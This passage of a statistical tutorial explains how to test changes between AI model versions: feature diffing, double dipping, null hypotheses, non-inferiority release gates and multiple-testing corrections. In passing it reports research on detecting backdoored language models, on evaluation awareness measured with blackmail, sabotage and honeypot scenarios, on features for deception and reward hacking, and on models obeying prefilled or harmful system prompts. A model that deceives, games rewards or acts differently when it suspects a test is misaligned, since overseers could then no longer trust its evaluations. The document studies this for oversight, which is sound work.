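Most model diffing searches for changed features rather than starting from a named group. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026), for instance, runs identical prompts through a clean model and a model with a backdoor (a hidden behaviour set off by a trigger), then selects the features that shift most. This is a sensible way to find candidates, but testing those features on the same prompts would prove nothing, because they were selected for their large shifts on those prompts.

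Suppose 10,000 independent features are active and none has truly changed. By chance, the ten largest increases will typically have one-sided p-values of about one in a thousand or less. If an evaluator tests the average change of those ten as a group, the group's p-value will be far below one in a billion. On new prompts, their average change would be close to zero.

Statisticians call this double dipping, which *Inference conditional on selection* (2026) defines as using the same data to select a question and to answer it. Double dipping is harder to notice when researchers name the group after selecting its features. Among ten features that rose by chance, a researcher may well find three or four with a common theme, and the theme then looks like a hypothesis that the data confirmed.

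Selective inference, a branch of statistics, can sometimes correct for such choices. *Automatic Statistical Test for Rationally Expressible Algorithms by Selective Inference* (2026) explains that the correction requires an exact description of all the data sets that would have led to the same selection. Such a description may exist if a computer program always takes the top ten features, but not if a person reads the list and picks out the interesting ones.

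Ebrahimpoor and colleagues' lower bounds on the share of changed items remain valid even if the group is chosen after looking at the data. They need a valid p-value for each feature, which can be computed across prompts if the feature fires often enough. However, TopK limits how many features can be active at once, and the resulting negative correlations could invalidate the Simes test on which the bounds depend.

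The simplest solution is to select the features on half the prompts and test them on the other half. This works for the self-contained null, at least for the two snapshots in question, but not for the competitive null. If an update changed many features, the ten that rose most will also rise more than the rest on new prompts, because the evaluator selected them for rising most. To find out whether evaluation-related features as a class rose more than other features, someone who has not seen the changes should go through the labels and list every evaluation-related feature, including those that did not rise.

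Early work on false discoveries among features addresses single features, not groups. In *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, Enkhbayar (2025) looked for features associated with positive or negative film reviews. The method creates a synthetic copy of each feature, called a knockoff. The knockoffs imitate the correlations between the real features but have no connection with the reviews' labels, so the number that score higher than their originals gives an estimate of how many discoveries are false. With a target of at most 10% false discoveries, Enkhbayar selected 129 of 512 features.

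The method needs more samples than features, so Enkhbayar first cut the dictionary from 32,768 features to the 512 most active, using 4,096 reviews. This would remove rare features, which might include the ones a safety team cares about most. The copies also follow a normal distribution, while real feature values are never negative and often zero, so the true rate of false discoveries could differ from the target. The review *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) still lists multiple-testing methods for screening thousands of neurons as something statisticians could develop.

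### Evaluation-related features in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 gives an example of model diffing before a release. Researchers trained one sparse autoencoder on the middle layer of a snapshot from post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. They checked that the autoencoder's reconstruction error and sparsity stayed stable on other snapshots, then compared an early post-training snapshot with the final model. They ranked the features by how much their average activation per token had risen, separately for each of several sets of prompts.

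Four of the prompt sets tempt the model to misbehave, for example by blackmailing someone. Several features related to fake or fictional content were among the ten that rose most on these sets. The table gives the ranks of four features that Anthropic singled out.

| Feature | Synthetic honeypots | Blackmail | Research sabotage | Financial crimes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake or suspicious content | 1 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
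| Machine-generated text | 9 | 1 | 8 | below 10 |
| Rationalism and AI safety | below 10 | 2 | below 10 | 9 |
| Fictional content and entities | below 10 | 7 | below 10 | below 10 |

A ranking compares each feature with all the others, so it comes closest to the competitive null. One of the four features is numbered 1,016,802, which suggests that the dictionary has more than a million entries. Reaching the top ten is therefore remarkable, but less so than the dictionary's size implies, because rare features can barely rise in an average over tokens. Anthropic gives no test or confidence interval for the rankings.

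Researchers also chose the group of four features after looking at the results. These features fill ten of the 40 places in the four lists. A feature for sexual roleplay appears in three of the lists and ranks first for financial crimes, and a feature for colons in structured data also appears in three. Neither fits the theme of evaluation or is among the features of interest. A group of every feature related to tests, fiction and fakery might have risen much less on average than these four.

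Anthropic's graph of the four features' average activations in the early and final snapshots looks more like a self-contained comparison, because it shows the features' own changes. It cannot serve as a test, since the researchers had picked these features because their activations rose. The graph also covers other prompt sets, two of which serve largely as controls. Features in general changed very little on ordinary documents from pretraining. Many changed a lot on random chat questions, but these were mostly features for the format of a conversation. Comparing the same features across different kinds of prompts does not test either null, but it can help rule out a rise that occurs on all text.

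The honeypot result is the cleanest of the four because Anthropic measured activations only on the prompts. On the other three sets, it included the models' responses, so if the final model writes that a scenario looks like a test, the features may simply be activating on that sentence. However, the honeypots closely resemble scenarios from the model's training, so the rise may be smaller on unfamiliar scenarios.

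Anthropic's conclusion that evaluation awareness grew is still plausible, because statements by the model that it was being tested also became more frequent during training. This behavioural evidence does not depend on the choice of features. A simple follow-up would measure the same four features on new scenarios unlike those in training.

The search found no features for deception or secrecy among those that changed, and Anthropic cautions that this does not rule out strategic deception. A top-ten list is a poor way to detect a change in deception features, because fifty of them could all rise substantially and still rank below formatting features. To detect such a change, a safety team would need to name the deception features in advance and apply a self-contained test that requires a minimum shift.

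The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes how Anthropic found features for a prespecified list of concepts, including deception, reward hacking (gaming the scoring of a task) and evaluation awareness. Researchers used these features to flag suspicious transcripts from training. This doesn't test whether a group of features shifted, but the same list could supply the groups for such a test.

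### Emotion representations before and after post-training

An evaluator who can name a concept in advance may not need a dictionary. Peng and colleagues argue that sparse autoencoders are most useful for discovering unknown concepts. They cite a comparison on 113 tasks in which classifiers using dictionary features detected known concepts no better than classifiers using the model's activations directly.

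Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, built a vector for each emotion directly from the activations of the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. They listed 171 emotion words and had the model write 1,200 short stories for each. For each emotion, they averaged the model's activations over its stories, subtracted the average over all the emotions, and removed directions that also varied in neutral text.

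They then compared the model before and after post-training, using the same vectors for both. For each prompt, they measured how closely the activations at the colon after "Assistant", just before the response, aligned with each vector. After post-training, vectors for restrained emotions such as brooding, gloomy and reflective were more active, while those for expressive emotions such as playful, exuberant and spiteful were less active.

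This design is closer to a self-contained test, because the researchers fixed the vectors without reference to the change and did not compare them with anything outside the list. The prompts were identical, and no response could affect the measurement. But the subtraction used to create the vectors makes the results for individual emotions partly competitive. The 171 vectors add up to zero, and so do their readings on any prompt when each is weighted by its vector's length. If the readings for gloomy and brooding rise, those for other emotions must fall. The study can therefore show that the balance between emotions changed, but not whether all of them became stronger or weaker together.

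The list of emotions came before the results, but the categories "restrained" and "expressive" seem to describe them. An evaluator could define such groups beforehand using psychologists' existing ratings of how pleasant and how intense each emotion is.

Across the 171 emotions, the changes on neutral questions correlated at 0.90 with the changes on emotionally challenging ones, although the changes were somewhat larger on the challenging prompts. This is the best evidence that the changes are not an accident of the prompts, because comparing the two sets works much like a test on fresh data. The correlation is weaker evidence than it would be with 171 independent points, because related emotions have similar vectors and so move together. Both sets also went through the same two models, so the agreement does not show that other training runs would produce the same changes.

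Sofroniew and colleagues assume that the vectors keep their meaning during post-training, citing the stability of representations in the earlier system card. Readings before and after post-training correlated at 0.83 on neutral prompts and 0.67 on challenging ones. Unlike a gene, which is the same gene in patients and controls, a feature could acquire a different role. In Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic found that the effects of individual features on behaviour often changed over post-training, which made it hard to explain new behaviour by a rise or fall in activation. Testing either null can establish that a feature's activation shifted, but evaluators would need further experiments to find out whether the model uses the feature as before.

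The study also doesn't show that post-training affected emotions more than other concepts. Post-training changes a great deal, so vectors for unrelated concepts might have moved just as far. Sofroniew and colleagues mention hunger, fatigue and disorientation as other human states that a model probably represents. Vectors for a few hundred such concepts, built from stories in the same way, would make a better complement than a dictionary with many inactive features.

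## A release check worked through under both nulls

In June 2026, Anthropic reported in its system card for Claude Sonnet 5 that the model improved on its predecessor Sonnet 4.6 on most measures of alignment, "with a few minor regressions in prefill and harmful-system-prompt susceptibility". A model is susceptible to prefill if it keeps misbehaving after a tester has written harmful replies in its name, and to harmful system prompts if it obeys a developer's harmful standing instructions. Later in the card, Anthropic adds a third regression, more cooperation with developers who ask the model to deceive users, and notes that all three behaviours remain rare.

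The figures come from an automated audit. A tester model runs about 2,900 sessions with each model, two for each of about 1,450 scenarios, and a judge model scores the transcripts on several dozen dimensions. Anthropic plots the average scores with 95% confidence intervals. The results include no p-values for the differences between models, no margin that separates a minor regression from a serious one, and no correction for the number of dimensions. Readers can't calculate the uncertainty of a difference from the two separate intervals, because both models were tested on the same scenarios and their errors may partly cancel.

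The wording implies the self-contained null, since it compares each behaviour with the same behaviour in Sonnet 4.6. A competitive test would be harsher here because most other measures improved, so a behaviour that stayed the same would have fallen behind the rest. Calling the regressions "minor" also implies that they are small, which a test of zero change cannot establish, whether or not it rejects the null.

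### One regression for both nulls

An evaluator can test both nulls with one regression. Let *t* be 0 for the old model and 1 for the new one, and let gᵢ be 1 if question *i* is medical and 0 otherwise. The score of question *i*, which belongs to cluster *c*, is then

yᵢₜ = α + γgᵢ + δt + θgᵢt + qᵢ + b_c t + eᵢₜ.

Here α is the old model's average on the non-medical questions, and γ is how much higher or lower it scored on medicine. The update changes the non-medical average by δ and the medical average by δ + θ, so the interaction term θ is the extra change in medicine. The term qᵢ covers how easy the question is for both versions, b_c is a random effect that lets each cluster change by its own amount, and eᵢₜ is the remaining noise. Subtracting the old score from the new one removes everything the two versions share:

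dᵢ = δ + θgᵢ + b_c + noise.

The self-contained null is δ + θ = 0, and the competitive null is θ = 0. In this form, the self-contained null concerns only the average change, not the change in each question.

To widen the standard error for clustering, the random effect has to apply to the change, as b_c does, and not just to the score. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, fits a similar regression to six models' answers to 1,497 MMLU-Pro questions. With a random effect for each subject alone, the standard error of a difference between two models was 1.57 points. Adding one for each question reduced it to 1.30, close to the 1.28 from an ordinary paired test. These random effects are the same for every model, so they cancel when one model's score is subtracted from another's. The regression then treats the paired differences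 as independent, so its close match with the paired test doesn't show that clustering is harmless.

### The numbers

This example uses an invented suite of 2,000 questions, 200 of them medical. The developers wrote the medical questions from 40 templates, five from each. After an update, the medical score falls by 7 points. The paired differences have a standard deviation of 0.40, which is about what we would see if 24 questions went from right to wrong and 10 went from wrong to right. The differences for questions from the same template have a correlation of 0.25.

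The variance inflation factor is 1 + 4 × 0.25 = 2. The standard error is 0.40/√200, or 2.83 points, if we ignore the templates, and 4.0 points if we allow for them. The other 1,800 questions are built the same way, and the score on them falls by 5 points. In the table, z is the change divided by its standard error, and a result is significant at the two-sided 5% level if z is beyond ±1.96.

| Comparison | Change in points | Standard error | z | p-value |
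|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, ignoring templates | −7 | 2.83 | −2.47 | 1.3% |
| Medicine, self-contained | −7 | 4.00 | −1.75 | 8% |
| The other 1,800 questions | −5 | 1.33 | −3.75 | 0.02% |
| Medicine minus the others, competitive | −2 | 4.22 | −0.47 | 64% |
| Whole suite | −5.2 | 1.26 | −4.11 | 0.004% |

The competitive test treats the errors in the medical and non-medical averages as independent. This matters little here, because a correlation of 0.5 between them would only move z from −0.47 to −0.57.

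These p-values are for comparing these two checkpoints on similar questions, so they allow for the choice of templates but not for a new training run. The evaluator can also test the narrower claim that the model got worse on these 200 questions. Of the 34 questions whose results changed, 24 changed for the worse and ten for the better, so the p-value is the chance of getting at least 24 heads in 34 fair coin tosses, which is 1.2%. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) recommends this calculation, called the exact one-sided McNemar test.

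### What "not significant" leaves open

The 95% interval for the change in medicine runs from −14.8 to +0.8 points, so an evaluator could truthfully report that the regression is not statistically significant. But the data are compatible with a fall twice as large as the one observed, as well as with no fall. The verdict also depends on using a two-sided test. The same result would be significant in a one-sided test, which looks only for falls and has a threshold of −1.645.

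The evaluator also cannot treat the two non-significant results together as reassurance. Both nulls can be true only if the other questions did not change either, which is very unlikely given a z of −3.75. If medicine did not change, its change was about 5 points better than that of the rest. If it changed by the same amount as the rest, the best estimate of its change is the whole suite's, −5.2 points, with an interval from −7.7 to −2.7.

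Developers use non-significant results to reassure readers. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) gives the share of acceptable responses to difficult prompts in nine categories of disallowed content. In six categories, the share is lower than for GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI concludes that the new model performs on par with the old one and adds that "for most categories, regressions are not statistically significant." It does not identify which regressions are significant or give the number of prompts beside the table.

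The number of prompts can decide whether a regression is reported as significant, because the same percentage drop gives a larger p-value on a smaller test. In the extremism category, the share fell from 100% to 92.5%. If there were 40 prompts, three responses became unacceptable, and the coin-toss p-value is 12.5%. If there were 80, six did, and the p-value is 1.6%.

### Non-inferiority and its margin

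In a non-inferiority test, the null hypothesis is that the new model is worse than the old one by at least some margin, and the evaluator approves the release only after rejecting that null. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) defines the margin as the largest difference that does not matter in practice, fixed before anyone sees the data.

*Beyond Point Estimates* (Hong, Lim and Bae, 2026) gives a version for clustered data. In the simplest case, the evaluator adds the margin to the observed change and divides by the clustered standard error. With a margin of 5 points, the statistic for medicine is (−7 + 5)/4 = −0.5. Medicine fails because this is well below the +1.645 needed to pass at the 5% level. Equivalently, the lower end of its interval is far below −5.

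*Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (Zhang, Wu and Qian, 2026) contrasts this test with two weaker rules. One uses only the observed change, and the other releases the model unless the data prove a fall beyond the margin. The table applies these three rules to the invented check, along with the rule implied by "not significant". The last three columns give the chance of release for different true changes, assuming a standard error of 4 points.

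| Release the model if... | Invented check | No true change | True fall of 5 | True fall of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the observed fall is at most 5 points | block | 89% | 50% | 11% |
| the fall is not significantly different from zero | release | 97% | 76% | 29% |
| the fall is not significantly larger than 5 points | release | 99.8% | 95% | 65% |
| the fall is significantly smaller than 5 points (non-inferiority) | block | 35% | 5% | 0.2% |

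Only the last rule limits the chance of releasing a model that fell by 5 points or more, but it would also block an unchanged model 65% of the time. With this much noise, the medical score has to rise by 1.6 points to pass.

*The Frontier Must Grow* (2026) describes a working release gate that blocks a model if its accuracy on any earlier release's test suite drops by more than 5 points. A check that nobody ran counts as failed. As stated, the limit applies to the observed drop, so the gate would block the invented update, but a model whose true drop is exactly 5 points would have about an even chance of passing. The gate has a more rigorous requirement for improvement, a significant sign test that counts each family of related items once.

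Developers often describe compressed models, which are cheaper copies that store their weights less precisely, as equivalent to the originals. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) examined 16 such claims and found that none declared a margin in advance. In a larger collection of public results, about 70% of 1,398 comparisons involving older models were inconclusive, meaning they neither established that the two models were within 2 points of each other nor detected a difference.

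Singh also gives a formula for the number of questions needed. For an 80% chance of passing when nothing has changed, it is

n = [(1.645 + 0.842) × standard deviation / margin]².

Singh applies the formula to equivalence, which requires ruling out a rise as well as a fall. The formula then gives only about a 60% chance of passing, and an 80% chance takes about 39% more questions. The formula is correct for non-inferiority. With a standard deviation of 0.40 and a margin of 0.05, it requires 396 independent questions, or about 790 questions from 158 templates at the correlation assumed here. Writing more questions from the existing 40 templates would never be enough, because the standard error would stay above 3.2 points and the test requires one of about 2.0 points.

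The margin should be based on the harm a fall would do, not widened until the available data can pass. A hospital might well consider five more wrong answers per hundred too many. Five releases that each lose a permitted 4 points leave a model 20 points worse, so Zhang and colleagues suggest comparing every release with a fixed reference or keeping a cumulative budget.

*TAME* (2026) tests rules for accepting successive edits to a model's prompt. A rule with no safety margin on the measured gain accepted 12 edits per run, 45% of which did not improve the average test score. In two of ten runs, a category's score fell more than 20 points below its starting level. With a margin of one or two standard errors, no category fell that far in any run.

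### Testing many categories

A suite with 40 measures and no true changes will produce one significant regression on average, since each two-sided test at the 5% level has a 2.5% chance of falsely detecting a regression. Some of the regressions in a long system card could therefore be due to chance.

Holm's method limits the chance of any false alarm to 5%. The evaluator sorts the *m* p-values from smallest to largest, compares the smallest with 5%/*m*, the next with 5%/(*m* − 1) and so on, and stops at the first one that misses its threshold. The Benjamini–Hochberg method instead limits the expected share of false alarms among the categories it flags. It compares the *k*-th smallest p-value with *k* × 5%/*m* and flags every category up to and including the last one that meets its threshold.

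Suppose the 1,800 other questions form nine categories of 200, with changes that average −5 points. The table lists the six categories that fell. The other four rose by 1 to 3 points.

| Category | Change | p-value | Holm threshold | Benjamini–Hochberg threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −13 | 0.12% | 0.50% | 0.5% |
| B | −11.5 | 0.40% | 0.56% | 1.0% |
| C | −10.5 | 0.87% | 0.63% | 1.5% |
| D | −9.5 | 1.8% | 0.71% | 2.0% |
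| E | −8.5 | 3.4% | 0.83% | 2.5% |
| Medicine | −7 | 8.0% | 1.0% | 3.0% |

Five categories are significant without correction, four under Benjamini–Hochberg and two under Holm. If the evaluator instead tests each category against the other nine, none is significant after either correction. But a joint test of whether all ten changed equally gives a p-value of about 0.6%. The update did affect categories differently, but the evaluator cannot reliably identify any one category that changed differently from the rest.

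Correction can also hide a general decline. If all ten categories had fallen by 5.2 points, each would have a z of −1.3, which is not significant even before correction. An evaluator who tested only the categories would miss the decline, although it would be clearly significant across the whole suite.

Whether a result remains significant after correction for multiple tests depends on the correction method and on which tests count as one family. In *ProactBench* (2026), three of six correlations between a new measure and existing benchmarks remained significant after Benjamini–Hochberg correction, but none did after Holm correction. In *After the Fix* (Zhang and Lin, 2026), a comparison of agent memories had a p-value of 2.5% after correction within a family of six tests, but was no longer significant after correction for all 24. Evaluators should therefore fix the family in advance. The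 software library *evalci* corrects for every comparison the user runs, including unreported ones.

Mandujano Reyes simulated all six pairwise comparisons among four equally good models, which are correlated tests. At least one comparison was falsely significant in 19% of simulations, compared with 26% for independent tests. Correlation does not change the average number of false alarms, so correlated tests produce them less often but more at a time.

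Holm's guarantee holds under any correlation, but the method becomes too strict when tests are strongly and positively correlated. If ten tests always gave the same result, they would amount to one test, and the right threshold would be 5%, not 0.5%. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, warns against familiar corrections such as Bonferroni's, which applies 5%/*m* to every test, when comparisons share items. Westfall and Young's resampling method uses the correlation. In a release check, the evaluator would swap the labels "old" and "new" at random for whole templates, recalculate z for every category and record the most extreme value. Repeating this many times gives a threshold that only 5% of the recorded values exceed. The method helps most when the same templates or questions appear in several categories.

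The usual proofs for Benjamini–Hochberg require independent or positively correlated tests. Competitive tests fail this condition because the categories' departures from the average add up to zero. With ten equal and otherwise independent categories, any two departures have a correlation of −1/9, which would probably have little effect on the procedure's error control. A stricter version, Benjamini–Yekutieli, is valid under any correlation but divides the thresholds by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*m*, which is 2.9 for ten tests. *Conduct Under Pressure* (2026), a study of how 60 models respond to pushy users, uses the stricter version because 65 of the 136 pairs of behaviours tested were negatively correlated. Six of the 17 behaviours remained significant, compared with seven under Benjamini–Hochberg.

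Zhang and colleagues prove that non-inferiority tests need no such correction if every category has to pass. A model with one unacceptable category can be released only if that category's own test errs, which happens at most 5% of the time, however many other categories there are. If the evaluator instead blocks release only when harm is proven, correction makes it more likely that an unacceptable model is released, because harm becomes harder to prove. In Zhang and colleagues' simulations, one category had fallen slightly further than the margin allowed. Testing for harm released the model 92.7% of the time with one category and 99.7% with 32. Non-inferiority testing released it less than 3% of the time in both cases.

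Requiring all ten categories to pass leaves the check with little power. If none of the categories had changed and each had a 35% chance of passing, all ten would pass about once in 40,000 attempts. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 1,700 questions per category. Zhang and colleagues had this problem with small image classifiers, with only 35 to 37 test images per class and a margin of 3 points. Their procedure kept the old model in every run, even when further training had raised average accuracy.

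### Which null for which decision

The decision to block a release depends on the total change, δ + θ. The hospital is worse off if the model's medicine score falls by 7 points, whatever happens to its coding score. So the hospital should test the self-contained contrast against a margin, and on these data it should keep the old model until it has more templates. A developer with many categories could reserve non-inferiority tests for the few where a fall would do the most harm, and also test the whole suite.

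A gate can also send a release to review instead of passing or blocking it. *AGO AI Quality Gate* (2026) calculates the probability that the pass rate fell by at least 3 points. It blocks the release if that probability reaches 80% and sends it to review if the probability reaches only a lower threshold. In simulations with 200 items, the probability averaged 64% after a true regression and 25% when nothing had changed, so a typical regression of the simulated size would lead to a review.

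To look for a cause, the engineer needs θ. Since the estimate is −2 points and scores clearly fell everywhere else, the engineer should probably look for a general fault first. But the interval for θ runs from about −10 to +6, which doesn't rule out serious extra damage to medicine, so the engineer should repeat the test after fixing the general fault. Reading the failures may help more than either test. For example, when GPT-5.5's score in the hate category fell from 94.3% to 86.8%, OpenAI traced the result to requests to translate offensive text, which its policies allow.

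Choosing what to repair first also means comparing categories, so the competitive null fits best. Benjamini–Hochberg is a reasonable correction because a false positive wastes only some engineering time. Ranking categories by size of change alone is unreliable. The difference between two categories has a standard error of 5.7 points, so the 6-point gap between category A and medicine could easily be chance. Priority also depends on how much harm a wrong answer does, and seven more wrong answers per hundred in medicine may matter more than 13 in trivia.

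A team that used only self-contained tests might treat one general fault as five separate problems and write new training data for each category. If it used only competitive tests, it would approve an update that made the model uniformly worse, and its results could depend on the choice of scale. The regression estimates δ + θ and θ from the same answers, so the team can report both, with their intervals, without further testing of the model.
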